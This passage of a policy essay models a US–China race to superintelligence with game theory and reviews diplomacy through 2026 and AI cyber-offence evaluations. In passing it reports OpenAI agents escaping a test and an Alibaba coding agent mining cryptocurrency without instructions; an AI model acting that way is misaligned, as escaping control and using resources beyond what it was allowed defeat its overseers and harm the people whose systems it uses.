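| 15% | 20% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 30% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −30 | Restraint is always best |

With risks of 5% and 8%, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get −8 when they could have had 0. A treaty could change this by penalising racing. A penalty above 4.5 would make restraint better against a rival that complies, and one above 6.5 would make it better even against a rival that races. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when states think their survival is at stake. If they are right, diplomacy cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma over superintelligence, and the case for it depends heavily on their claim that the states are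 in a stag hunt.

With 15% and 20%, each state wants to do what the other does. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth −23.5(1 − q) and racing is worth −6.5q − 20(1 − q). Holding back is better if 6.5q is greater than 3.5(1 − q), which means q has to be above 35%. A government could therefore choose to hold back even if it distrusted its rival quite strongly.

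If the risk of disaster is 15% when one state races and 30% when both do, the second racer adds so much danger that a state should hold back even if its rival doesn't. Neither needs a treaty to do so, as long as both judge the risk accurately.

The debate mostly ignores a fourth game, chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If the risk is 5% with one racer but 20% with two, a state wants to race when its rival holds back but not when its rival races. Each government would try to convince the other that it could no longer stop. It would be a mistake for a state to reassure its rival that it will hold back, because the rival would then race.

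The harm from losing doesn't affect the 9% threshold, since a state whose rival holds back can't lose the race. But it matters when the rival might race. If the harm is 50 instead of 10, the state in the stag hunt needs to be 77% sure that its rival will hold back, up from 35%. The case in which restraint was always best also becomes a stag hunt, with a threshold of about 68%. So a politician who says that there is no day after tomorrow if China wins makes an agreement harder to reach, even if everyone agrees about the risk of catastrophe.

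### Each government's own estimate

The risks in the table are each government's own estimates. A government that puts them at 5% and 8% will race even if the true figures are ten times as high. Two governments can also have different estimates. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates with sliders.

Suppose a sceptical government believes the first row of the table and a worried government believes the second. The sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried government would prefer that both stop, but it knows its rival will race, so it races too, because it expects −20 from racing and −23.5 from stopping alone. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other thinks has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe.

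If the worried government believes the third row instead, it holds back and the sceptic races alone. The sceptic expects to gain 4.5, while the worried government expects to lose 23.5. Its fear prevents a more dangerous two-sided race but leaves the sceptic unopposed. A campaign that frightened only one government could have this result, so advocates of a halt need to show how their evidence would reach both.

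Even when two governments both believe the second row, both will race if each thinks there is less than a 35% chance that the other will hold back, perhaps because it takes the other for a sceptic. A frank exchange of views could help a lot here, but a sceptical government has a good reason to fake alarm. In the first row, a racing state gets 4.5 if its rival holds back and −8 if its rival races, so it gains 12.5 by talking its rival into restraint. Expressions of concern are therefore weak evidence unless the government also gives something up, for example by delaying its own projects.

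Governments may also trust themselves more than each other. Suppose each thinks the risk is 5% if it races alone, but 20% whenever its rival races. Racing alone is worth 4.5, holding back alone is worth −28, and both racing is worth −20. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, even though both governments think the technology is very dangerous in the wrong hands. To change their choice, someone would have to convince each government that its own engineers could lose control too.

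### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that in a race already under way, the threat of a catastrophe won't necessarily make states hold back, however bad it would be. In the example, if a second racer adds no danger, p1 and p2 both equal p. A state whose rival is racing then gets −100p if it joins in and −10(1 − p) − 100p if it doesn't. The catastrophe lowers its expected payoff by 100p either way, so the state can ignore that risk and race to avoid losing. The same would be true if a catastrophe lowered its payoff by 100,000 instead of 100.

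Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In his model, the runner-up gets almost nothing and a disaster hurts both sides equally. He finds that a worse disaster even widens the range of conditions in which states deploy AI at an expected loss. He concludes that "warning shots", disasters that don't end humanity, won't slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. If he is right, the Harris brothers are wrong to expect a deal after an AI Chernobyl.

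But the cancellation depends on the rival carrying on. If p1 and p2 are both 15%, the states are in a stag hunt, and holding back is the better choice if the rival is at least 57% likely to do the same. A disaster might persuade both leaders to stop together even if it would persuade neither to stop alone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, studies the choice before a race begins. According to Tan's summary, it finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) finds that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

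Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage and requiring the winner to share its prize. In the example, if the winner had to split its gains equally, a state would get the same whether it or its rival won, so it would have no reason to hurry. Liability looks less promising between states, because no court could make a superpower pay.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind the Subversion outcome, gives formulas for how bad a catastrophe would have to be. The paper assumes that a pause is safe, that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and that racing improves a state's odds against a rival that pauses. It counts a safe win as 1 and, in the most hostile case, a safe loss as 0.

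By the paper's formulas, two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence will both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. If the states are less sure what it takes, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to bring victory.

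These thresholds are surprisingly low, since most people would think human extinction much more than nine times as bad as winning is good. They are low partly because the risk is assumed to be 15%, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A government that thinks the risk is 2% would be deterred only by a much worse catastrophe. The choice of 15% deserves more suspicion than the algebra, which anyone can check, because two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

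### Rivalry, information and safety research

States also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the first paper to model this choice formally. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is set by chance, and each team chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus precautions wins. If the winner's level of precautions is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Enmity between teams ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

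The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when differences in skill can be as large as differences in precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but the comparisons between them are useful. Less enmity reduces the risk in every column. More teams usually increase it, although they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than precautions. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and two teams that learn they are closely matched both take fewer precautions to get ahead.

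Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the race. They call a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners on safety. When a race is less decisive, states are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, but secrecy is safer when the race is very decisive.

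The best historical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues give is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate figures from Moscow might have prevented the race. That may be right, but the United States kept building after it learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

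When states see a race as decisive, news that a rival is close may make them less careful. If so, the best time to exchange information is early, while nobody knows which line of research will succeed. Governments that think superintelligence is one or two models away will see the race as decisive, so proposals for openness should explain why such news wouldn't make them less careful.

Safety research can also make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose scientists find a technique that cuts the risks in the first example from 15% and 20% to 5% and 8%. The states were in a stag hunt and might both have held back, with no risk. They are now in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and the chance of catastrophe is 8%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds a similar effect in a model where two states learn about a technology over time and decide when to deploy it and how powerful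 a version to use. In one example, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if its risk is below about 17%. Above that, the state that is behind can wait, and above 20% the leader waits too. A small improvement in safety can therefore lead states to deploy a dangerous technology when they would otherwise have waited.

Partial progress in safety research is dangerous when it persuades a cautious government to deploy the technology. But if two states are so hostile that they would deploy it anyway, anything that makes it safer helps, so this is not an argument against safety research in general.

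Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can compete without cutting corners. A state in between, which they call a frustrated laggard, may decide that cutting corners is its only chance. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win with. China, a few months behind and short of chips, looks like a frustrated laggard. Export controls might push it so far behind that it gives up, but they might also leave it frustrated. The researchers warn in their draft against using the model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

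A leader could instead offer the laggard a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) analyse such a pact in *The IAEA Solution*. The pact needs no outside enforcer, but when the prize for leading is large, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate.

### When each side can respond

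In most of these models, states choose only once, but real governments can watch each other and change course. Suppose each new generation of AI models is a small version of the prisoner's dilemma in the table. A state that cheats gains 4.5 once, but if its rival then races in every later round, it loses 8 each time. Holding back is better if the chance of another round is at least 36%. This reasoning applies to ordinary AI products, but not to a superintelligence that would settle the contest.

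In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race in which two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than the firms can. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

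Suppose that racing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, that a rival racing at full speed lowers them by 10%, and that safety research advances at half that speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both slow to the pace of safety research. The outcome depends on the yearly risk of disaster from racing, which the two economists express as a single rate for the whole race.

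- Below 5%, the firms race. Both prefer this, because the extra growth is worth more than the risk.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or pace. Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races.
- Above 10%, an all-out race can't last, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

In the middle range of perceived risk, the game is a stag hunt, and there is no prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that speeds up can't get far ahead before its rival follows. The lowest range is a problem for supporters of pacing, because two governments that think the risk is that small have no shared problem to solve, and better monitoring won't create one.

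Secrecy brings the prisoner's dilemma back, since a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. With the same figures and future profits discounted at 15% a year, a yearly risk of 6% sustains pacing as long as neither firm can hide its progress for more than about two years. At a yearly risk of 5.2%, five months of secrecy is enough to end pacing. Five months is a realistic delay, because companies often use models internally before releasing them. Rivals who are barely worried enough to pace therefore need much better information about each other than rivals who are very worried.

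Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals is dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The results differ mainly because teams in Armstrong's model choose only once, so they can use what they learn about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can notice when a rival speeds up and respond, which discourages the rival from doing so. Governments should therefore be more willing to share information if they have agreed on what to do with it.

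The models also differ on the effect of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep their progress in line with safety can then advance faster and give up less. In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research makes the riskiest version of a technology more tempting. Anyone whose proposal relies on safety research should say whether that research will mainly shorten the wait or make skipping the wait less dangerous.

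### A danger line that nobody can find

The first example treats racing as a single decision, but governments and companies develop AI one model at a time. At some point they may cross a line beyond which nobody can control the next model. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a laboratory experiment with 400 students in Germany to test how people behave near such a line (*Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, 2012).

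The students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 chips, ten worth 10 cents and ten worth a euro, and could keep them or pay them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group five cents. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips at the end, everyone lost 15 euros. The students could propose a target and pledge contributions before they played, but nobody had to keep a pledge.

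When the students knew the line was at 150 chips, most groups reached it. They did about as well when they knew the line but not the loss, which could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. But when the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

This happens because knowing the line turns the students' problem from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the line is at 150 and the other nine students have contributed 135 chips, the tenth can save herself 15 euros by adding 15 chips, which cost her six euros. If the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the problem remains a prisoner's dilemma. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which is worth at most 15 cents to her, and every chip also pays her five cents. A one-euro chip therefore costs her much more than she gains from it, but it is worth up to two euros to the group, so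 everyone would like the others to contribute.

AI looks more like the second version. Researchers disagree about whether there is a point of no return, and nobody can say how many model generations away it is. Each new model adds a little risk and gives its developer a definite advantage. Suppose one more step adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 100 for each state, and gives the state that takes it an advantage worth 1.5 at its rival's expense. That state gains 0.5 on balance, so it takes the step. If both states do, the advantages cancel out and the added risk leaves each with an expected loss of 2. So two governments could sincerely agree that superintelligence would be a disaster and still take every step towards it.

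Students playing for a few euros are a rough guide to governments. The United States and China are also only two players, so each bears half of the harm it does to the pair, whereas a student in a group of ten bore a tenth. Each country therefore has more reason to hold back. Still, the experiment gives a good reason to look for a clear line. A treaty can set one, such as MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but everyone knows that a training run slightly above it won't end the world. The treaty would therefore need penalties to enforce its limit, whereas a real and visible threshold for catastrophe would deter states without them.

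### What an analysis has to show

A proposal should begin with what each government thinks the risks are, both if it races alone and if its rival races too. The evidence has to be about the government's own beliefs, because a survey of scientists shows only what the government might come to believe. The proposal also has to cover whether each government thinks the risk is smaller when it controls the technology itself, and how it weighs winning, losing and a catastrophe against each other. Nobody can measure these beliefs and preferences exactly, but a range for each is enough to show which games are plausible.

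The proposal then has to suit the games that fit the evidence. If both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma fit, an author might design for the prisoner's dilemma to be safe. But strict inspections and penalties are harder to accept, so two governments in a stag hunt could fail to sign a treaty because it was much stricter than they needed.

The models also leave out the number of states and the divisions within governments, which a real proposal must consider. Suppose a state benefits from restraint only if there is at least a 35% chance that nobody else races, and each rival independently has a 60% chance of holding back. With one rival the chance that nobody else races is 60%, with two it is 36%, and with three it is 22%, so a third rival is enough to restart the race. As for divisions within governments, Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also competes for power at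 home on a four-year cycle, so the best choice for the country may not be the best choice for the president. An author who writes that "the United States" prefers restraint should say which officials do and whether they could make the decision.

Finally, an author should work out how far off the estimates could be before the advice would change. If a plan works only when a government puts the risk of racing alone above 9%, its author has to explain what would persuade a sceptical government that the risk is that high, and how a rival would know that the government had been persuaded.

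## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

No government publishes its estimate of the chance that superintelligence would end in catastrophe, so an author has to infer it from what officials say and do. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI often enough to provide some evidence. The discussions began in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, where Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI's dangers.

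### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, gives a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*. He calls his counterparts professional and courteous, but says they "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

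China's foreign ministry published a milder account at the time. It described the exchange as constructive, said China wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, and confirmed that China had objected to American restrictions. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times attributes the failure partly to the Americans wanting to discuss technical matters while the Chinese wanted a broader conversation. The accounts agree that export controls came up but differ on why.

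The Americans also disagree with each other about how Chinese officials viewed the extreme risks. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, thinks they found the risks abstract and saw any American offer to limit a technology as a trap. Center says they chose not to take the risks seriously. If Sullivan is right, better evidence could change Beijing's mind, but if Center is right, Beijing was holding out for something in return and evidence won't be enough. The Geneva talks produced no verifiable commitment, and the officials never held a second round.

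In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement. An officer who launches a missile because a computer recommends it has still made the decision, and the wording doesn't cover AI that detects attacks or proposes targets. Neither government offered the other a way to check the promise, and both probably gave up little by making it, since a leader has hardly anything to gain by letting a machine start a nuclear war.

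The Lima agreement shows that Beijing did not dismiss every danger. China had warned of miscalculation and escalation in a 2021 paper on military AI, which Lonergan also quotes. The agreement therefore addressed a risk that Beijing had recognised for years, unlike the one it had dismissed six months earlier. Sullivan called the agreement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but he says it didn't seem interested.

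### Three summits in 2026

After their next conversation, at a meeting in October 2025, Trump said he and Xi had discussed sales of American chips and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying them, Fortune (2025) reported. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic's Mythos model revived interest in a dialogue on AI after its ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

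In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI despite recent tension between their governments. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the White House had just accused Chinese organisations of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. Two days before Trump landed, it adds, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as a Chinese agent. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit promoted deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

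The talks did not restart for four months. American officials had hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi came to Washington, and they wanted a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. Instead, AI became one item in trade talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held days before the summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as candid and constructive, the usual wording in Chinese state media.

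The Washington summit on 24 September had more definite results. The White House announced a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Beijing, as Lonergan quotes it, was less specific, saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control. A few days later Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

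Compliance with the incident channel is harder to check than a meeting deadline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count and what each government would have to tell the other. A government that kept quiet about an escaped model would not clearly have broken its word. Lonergan calls these arrangements confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. They include no verification or enforcement. On 10 November, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

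The most ambitious and least certain promise came from Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But he gave two versions of the agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One covered "any military decisions" and the other only the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that finds and attacks a single lorry by itself would break the first version but not the second. Bessent also did not say whether a human has to approve each attack or only switch the system on.

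VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he does not mention armed forces.

A difference in terminology gives a small reason to be cautious about American reports of what China has accepted. After the September summit, the White House said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", and in November Trump said Xi liked the term. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen still calls it artificial intelligence. Xi may have just been polite about the name, and perhaps about military decisions too. Or he may have made the promise but kept it off paper so that it wouldn't bind his generals. Either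 way, it would be very hard to hold him to it.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be, when they would come or how they would apply to the two countries. Neither government is known to have promised anything at the three summits that would slow its own AI development.

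### Two readings of Beijing's aims

The case for staying ahead assumes that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. But many American specialists believe that Beijing wants AI mainly for its economy, and wants it without depending on American suppliers. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several races where Americans see one, and that they concentrate on uses such as manufacturing and humanoid robots.

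Chinese policy documents mostly fit this reading. In August 2025 the government issued its "AI Plus" guidelines, which aim for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The guidelines set no date for general AI. China had published its Global AI Governance Action Plan that July, three days after Trump's plan for winning the race. The Chinese plan covers infrastructure, open-source models, safety testing and help for poorer countries, but it proposes no limit on what models can do. A year later China and 28 other countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai. Through these policies the government is seeking customers and influence, which it might want whether or not it also wanted superintelligence.

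Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, does not believe that China has chosen to be behind. He told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", that the heads of top laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. China's latest five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. In April the White House accused Chinese companies of copying but did not say that Beijing approved. By September the FBI and the National Security Agency thought that the Chinese government probably knew.

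Most of this evidence fits both readings. A country short of chips or money will concentrate on applications whether or not it prefers them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said in May that OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading publicly traded Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion. A laboratory's ambition to build superintelligence is evidence of what its founder wants, which may not be what the Communist Party wants.

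Beijing's decisions about Nvidia's chips are better evidence of its priorities than speeches are, because refusing chips means giving up computing power. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules, and reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. The United States has since allowed sales of the much better H200. Yet Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of them while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government in a desperate hurry to reach superintelligence would have taken every chip on offer, but Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress for the sake of independence.

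This evidence still has limits, because the H200 is only Nvidia's second-tier chip and Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres abroad. When the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals on 16 November, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. Beijing evidently wants advanced computing but doesn't want Washington to be able to cut it off. A country preparing for a long race would behave in the same way, so Beijing's behaviour is stronger evidence against a crash programme than against an ambition to win eventually.

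The distinction matters for getting China's agreement. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10 and a catastrophe −100, a state whose rival held back would stop racing only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 9%. If China values superintelligence at 2 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 2/102, or about 2%. An economically minded China would be much easier to persuade if it took the danger seriously, but officials who called the danger academic in 2024 may have put the risk below even 2%.

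### What Beijing is afraid of

Chinese officials seem more worried about AI's risks than they were. Center, who has little reason to flatter them, says that more Chinese researchers take the risks seriously and that the leadership discusses them more openly. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has told state media that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. In September a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. China has also had its own scares. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had started mining cryptocurrency without instructions, and in March 2026 the government banned state employees from using a popular agent that might leak data.

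Beijing also fears, however, what others might do with AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September. He warned that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread political rumours and that some countries could use American models to mass-produce cyberweapons. He promised better tools for assessing risks and more cooperation with other countries, especially poorer ones, but he didn't mention talks with Washington. A government that mainly fears American AI, rather than losing control of its own, has a reason to speed up instead of slowing down. If both governments trust only themselves, they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

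The same record is a problem for supporters of deterrence by sabotage, who expect China to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. Chinese officials who believed that in 2024 would probably not have called the subject theoretical, unless they were hiding their alarm. They may believe it now, but showing that would require more recent evidence than the Geneva talks.

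China's response to Amodei's slowdown proposal reveals less about its view of a slowdown than the headlines suggested. When a reporter asked about his essay on 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). Because Amodei also wanted tighter chip controls, Beijing would have objected even if it had liked the slowdown. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the obvious question from China's side: what would cooperation on safety look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power? Washington has never offered a mutual slowdown without the controls, so we don't know how China would reply to one.

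Center thinks Beijing may see American restraint as an opportunity. While American companies argued over whether their systems were safe, Chinese companies could keep selling theirs around the world. He has no direct evidence of such a plan, but it would suit an economically minded government at least as well as one racing to superintelligence. If China wants markets more than superintelligence, it might sign a ban on superintelligence and still decline to slow its ordinary products.

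### Washington's two policies

American conduct is also hard to interpret. At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Yet for much of the previous 15 months, his government had been making it easier for China to buy American chips.

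*A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration loosened its controls on chip exports to China. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia and AMD to resume selling some advanced AI chips there if they paid the US Treasury 15% of the revenue. Trump had asked for 20%. In December he approved sales of the H200 for a 25% share. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for such exports with case-by-case review. The administration then changed direction, restricting remote access in November, and Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips". He said he would also accept selling none, but that China would then make its own.

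Bauerle Danzman concludes that the United States has no coherent strategy for competing in technology and is selling access to the highest bidder. She draws on the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, who argue that the central purpose of the administration's foreign deals is to enrich insiders. This is a hostile reading, and her main example of private gain concerns the United Arab Emirates, not China. A friendlier reading is that the administration wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, as Sacks has recommended. On either reading, the sales are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the race, in which a few months' lead could decide everything. The Biden administration, which aimed for as large a lead as possible, acted more consistently with that version.

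Part of the inconsistency comes from disagreement among officials. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Anyone who cites Bessent's fears as the American position therefore has to account for Lutnick's support for sales, and for the fact that the president has listened to both men.

Washington has been more consistent on the dialogue. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Center, a former American negotiator, advised American negotiators to test and verify any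 Chinese promise and to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI". Center approves of this policy and Cui does not, but they describe it in similar terms, so their description is probably accurate. Washington will discuss measures to prevent accidents if they don't threaten its lead, but it has given no sign that it would accept any that do.

Washington's willingness to talk to Beijing has changed quickly. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they viewed AI as a winner-take-all race. By the end of September, the White House had agreed to a formal dialogue. Supporters of a halt can take some encouragement from the fact that this happened without a mass-casualty disaster. But agreeing to talks is much easier for a government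 than giving up on beating its rival.

### Bargaining words and settled preferences

Officials who expect to negotiate have good reason to exaggerate what they want and hide what they would accept, so it helps to see whether they repeat their claims after the bargaining ends. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said almost the same thing about winning as he had in September. The remark now looks more like a conviction than an opening bid, although the bargaining hasn't fully ended, since the two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in December. China's complaint about export controls has lasted even longer, from Geneva in 2024 to the new rules of November 2026.

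Repeated statements are still weak evidence of a state's aims. Xi can call for human control over AI at every summit without giving up anything, whereas Chinese companies lose time and money by doing without Nvidia's chips. Judged by what China has given up, independence is the best-supported of Beijing's aims. The evidence that Beijing is concerned about losing control of AI is much weaker, because China has yet to give up anything for the sake of safety in its dealings with Washington. The evidence of American concern is weak for the same reason.

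Authors should also ask what a speaker gains from being believed. According to the Los Angeles Times, China presented itself as the weaker party when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration over cyberattacks. Washington later decided that the agreements had put American companies at a disadvantage. A Chinese diplomat who says that China has no interest in superintelligence may be telling the truth, but he is also arguing that the Americans should do most of the stopping. Chinese laboratory heads who say they may never catch up have less to gain abroad, though they may be asking their own government for help.

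An author who claims to know what a government believes should therefore say whom its officials were addressing, and identify a decision they would have made differently if they had believed something else. Fear and ambition need separate evidence, since a government may care little about superintelligence and still think it harmless. The author should also say what evidence would count against the claim. If China began to buy H200s in large numbers, that would weaken the view that it puts independence before speed. If Beijing published the Shenzhen understanding in its own words, or if either government used the new channel to report an embarrassing failure at one of its own laboratories, that would be better evidence of concern than anything either has said so far. Until such signs appear, a proposal that works only if China wants economic growth, or only if Washington means what it says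 about winning, relies on a guess about that government's aims.

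## What states would give up: military and economic gains from advanced AI

Under a halt to training, governments would keep the AI they already have. Armed forces and companies could keep finding new uses for existing models, so a country would give up only what better models would have added. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 10, a state whose rival held back would stop if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 9%. If officials believed that existing models could supply half of what they hoped to gain by winning, the added value of winning would fall to 5 and the threshold to about 5%.

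### Cyber operations

The best public evidence about military gains concerns cyber operations, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on them. AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend.

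In December AISI published results from a harder test, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A country that had stopped training after GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed that improvement. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below its highest cyber rating, which it reserves for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

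The two newer models ran without their usual safeguards, which is probably how an intelligence agency would want to use them. But the tests used a simulated company network rather than a military one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. The results are therefore better evidence about attacks on ordinary companies than about attacks on military networks.

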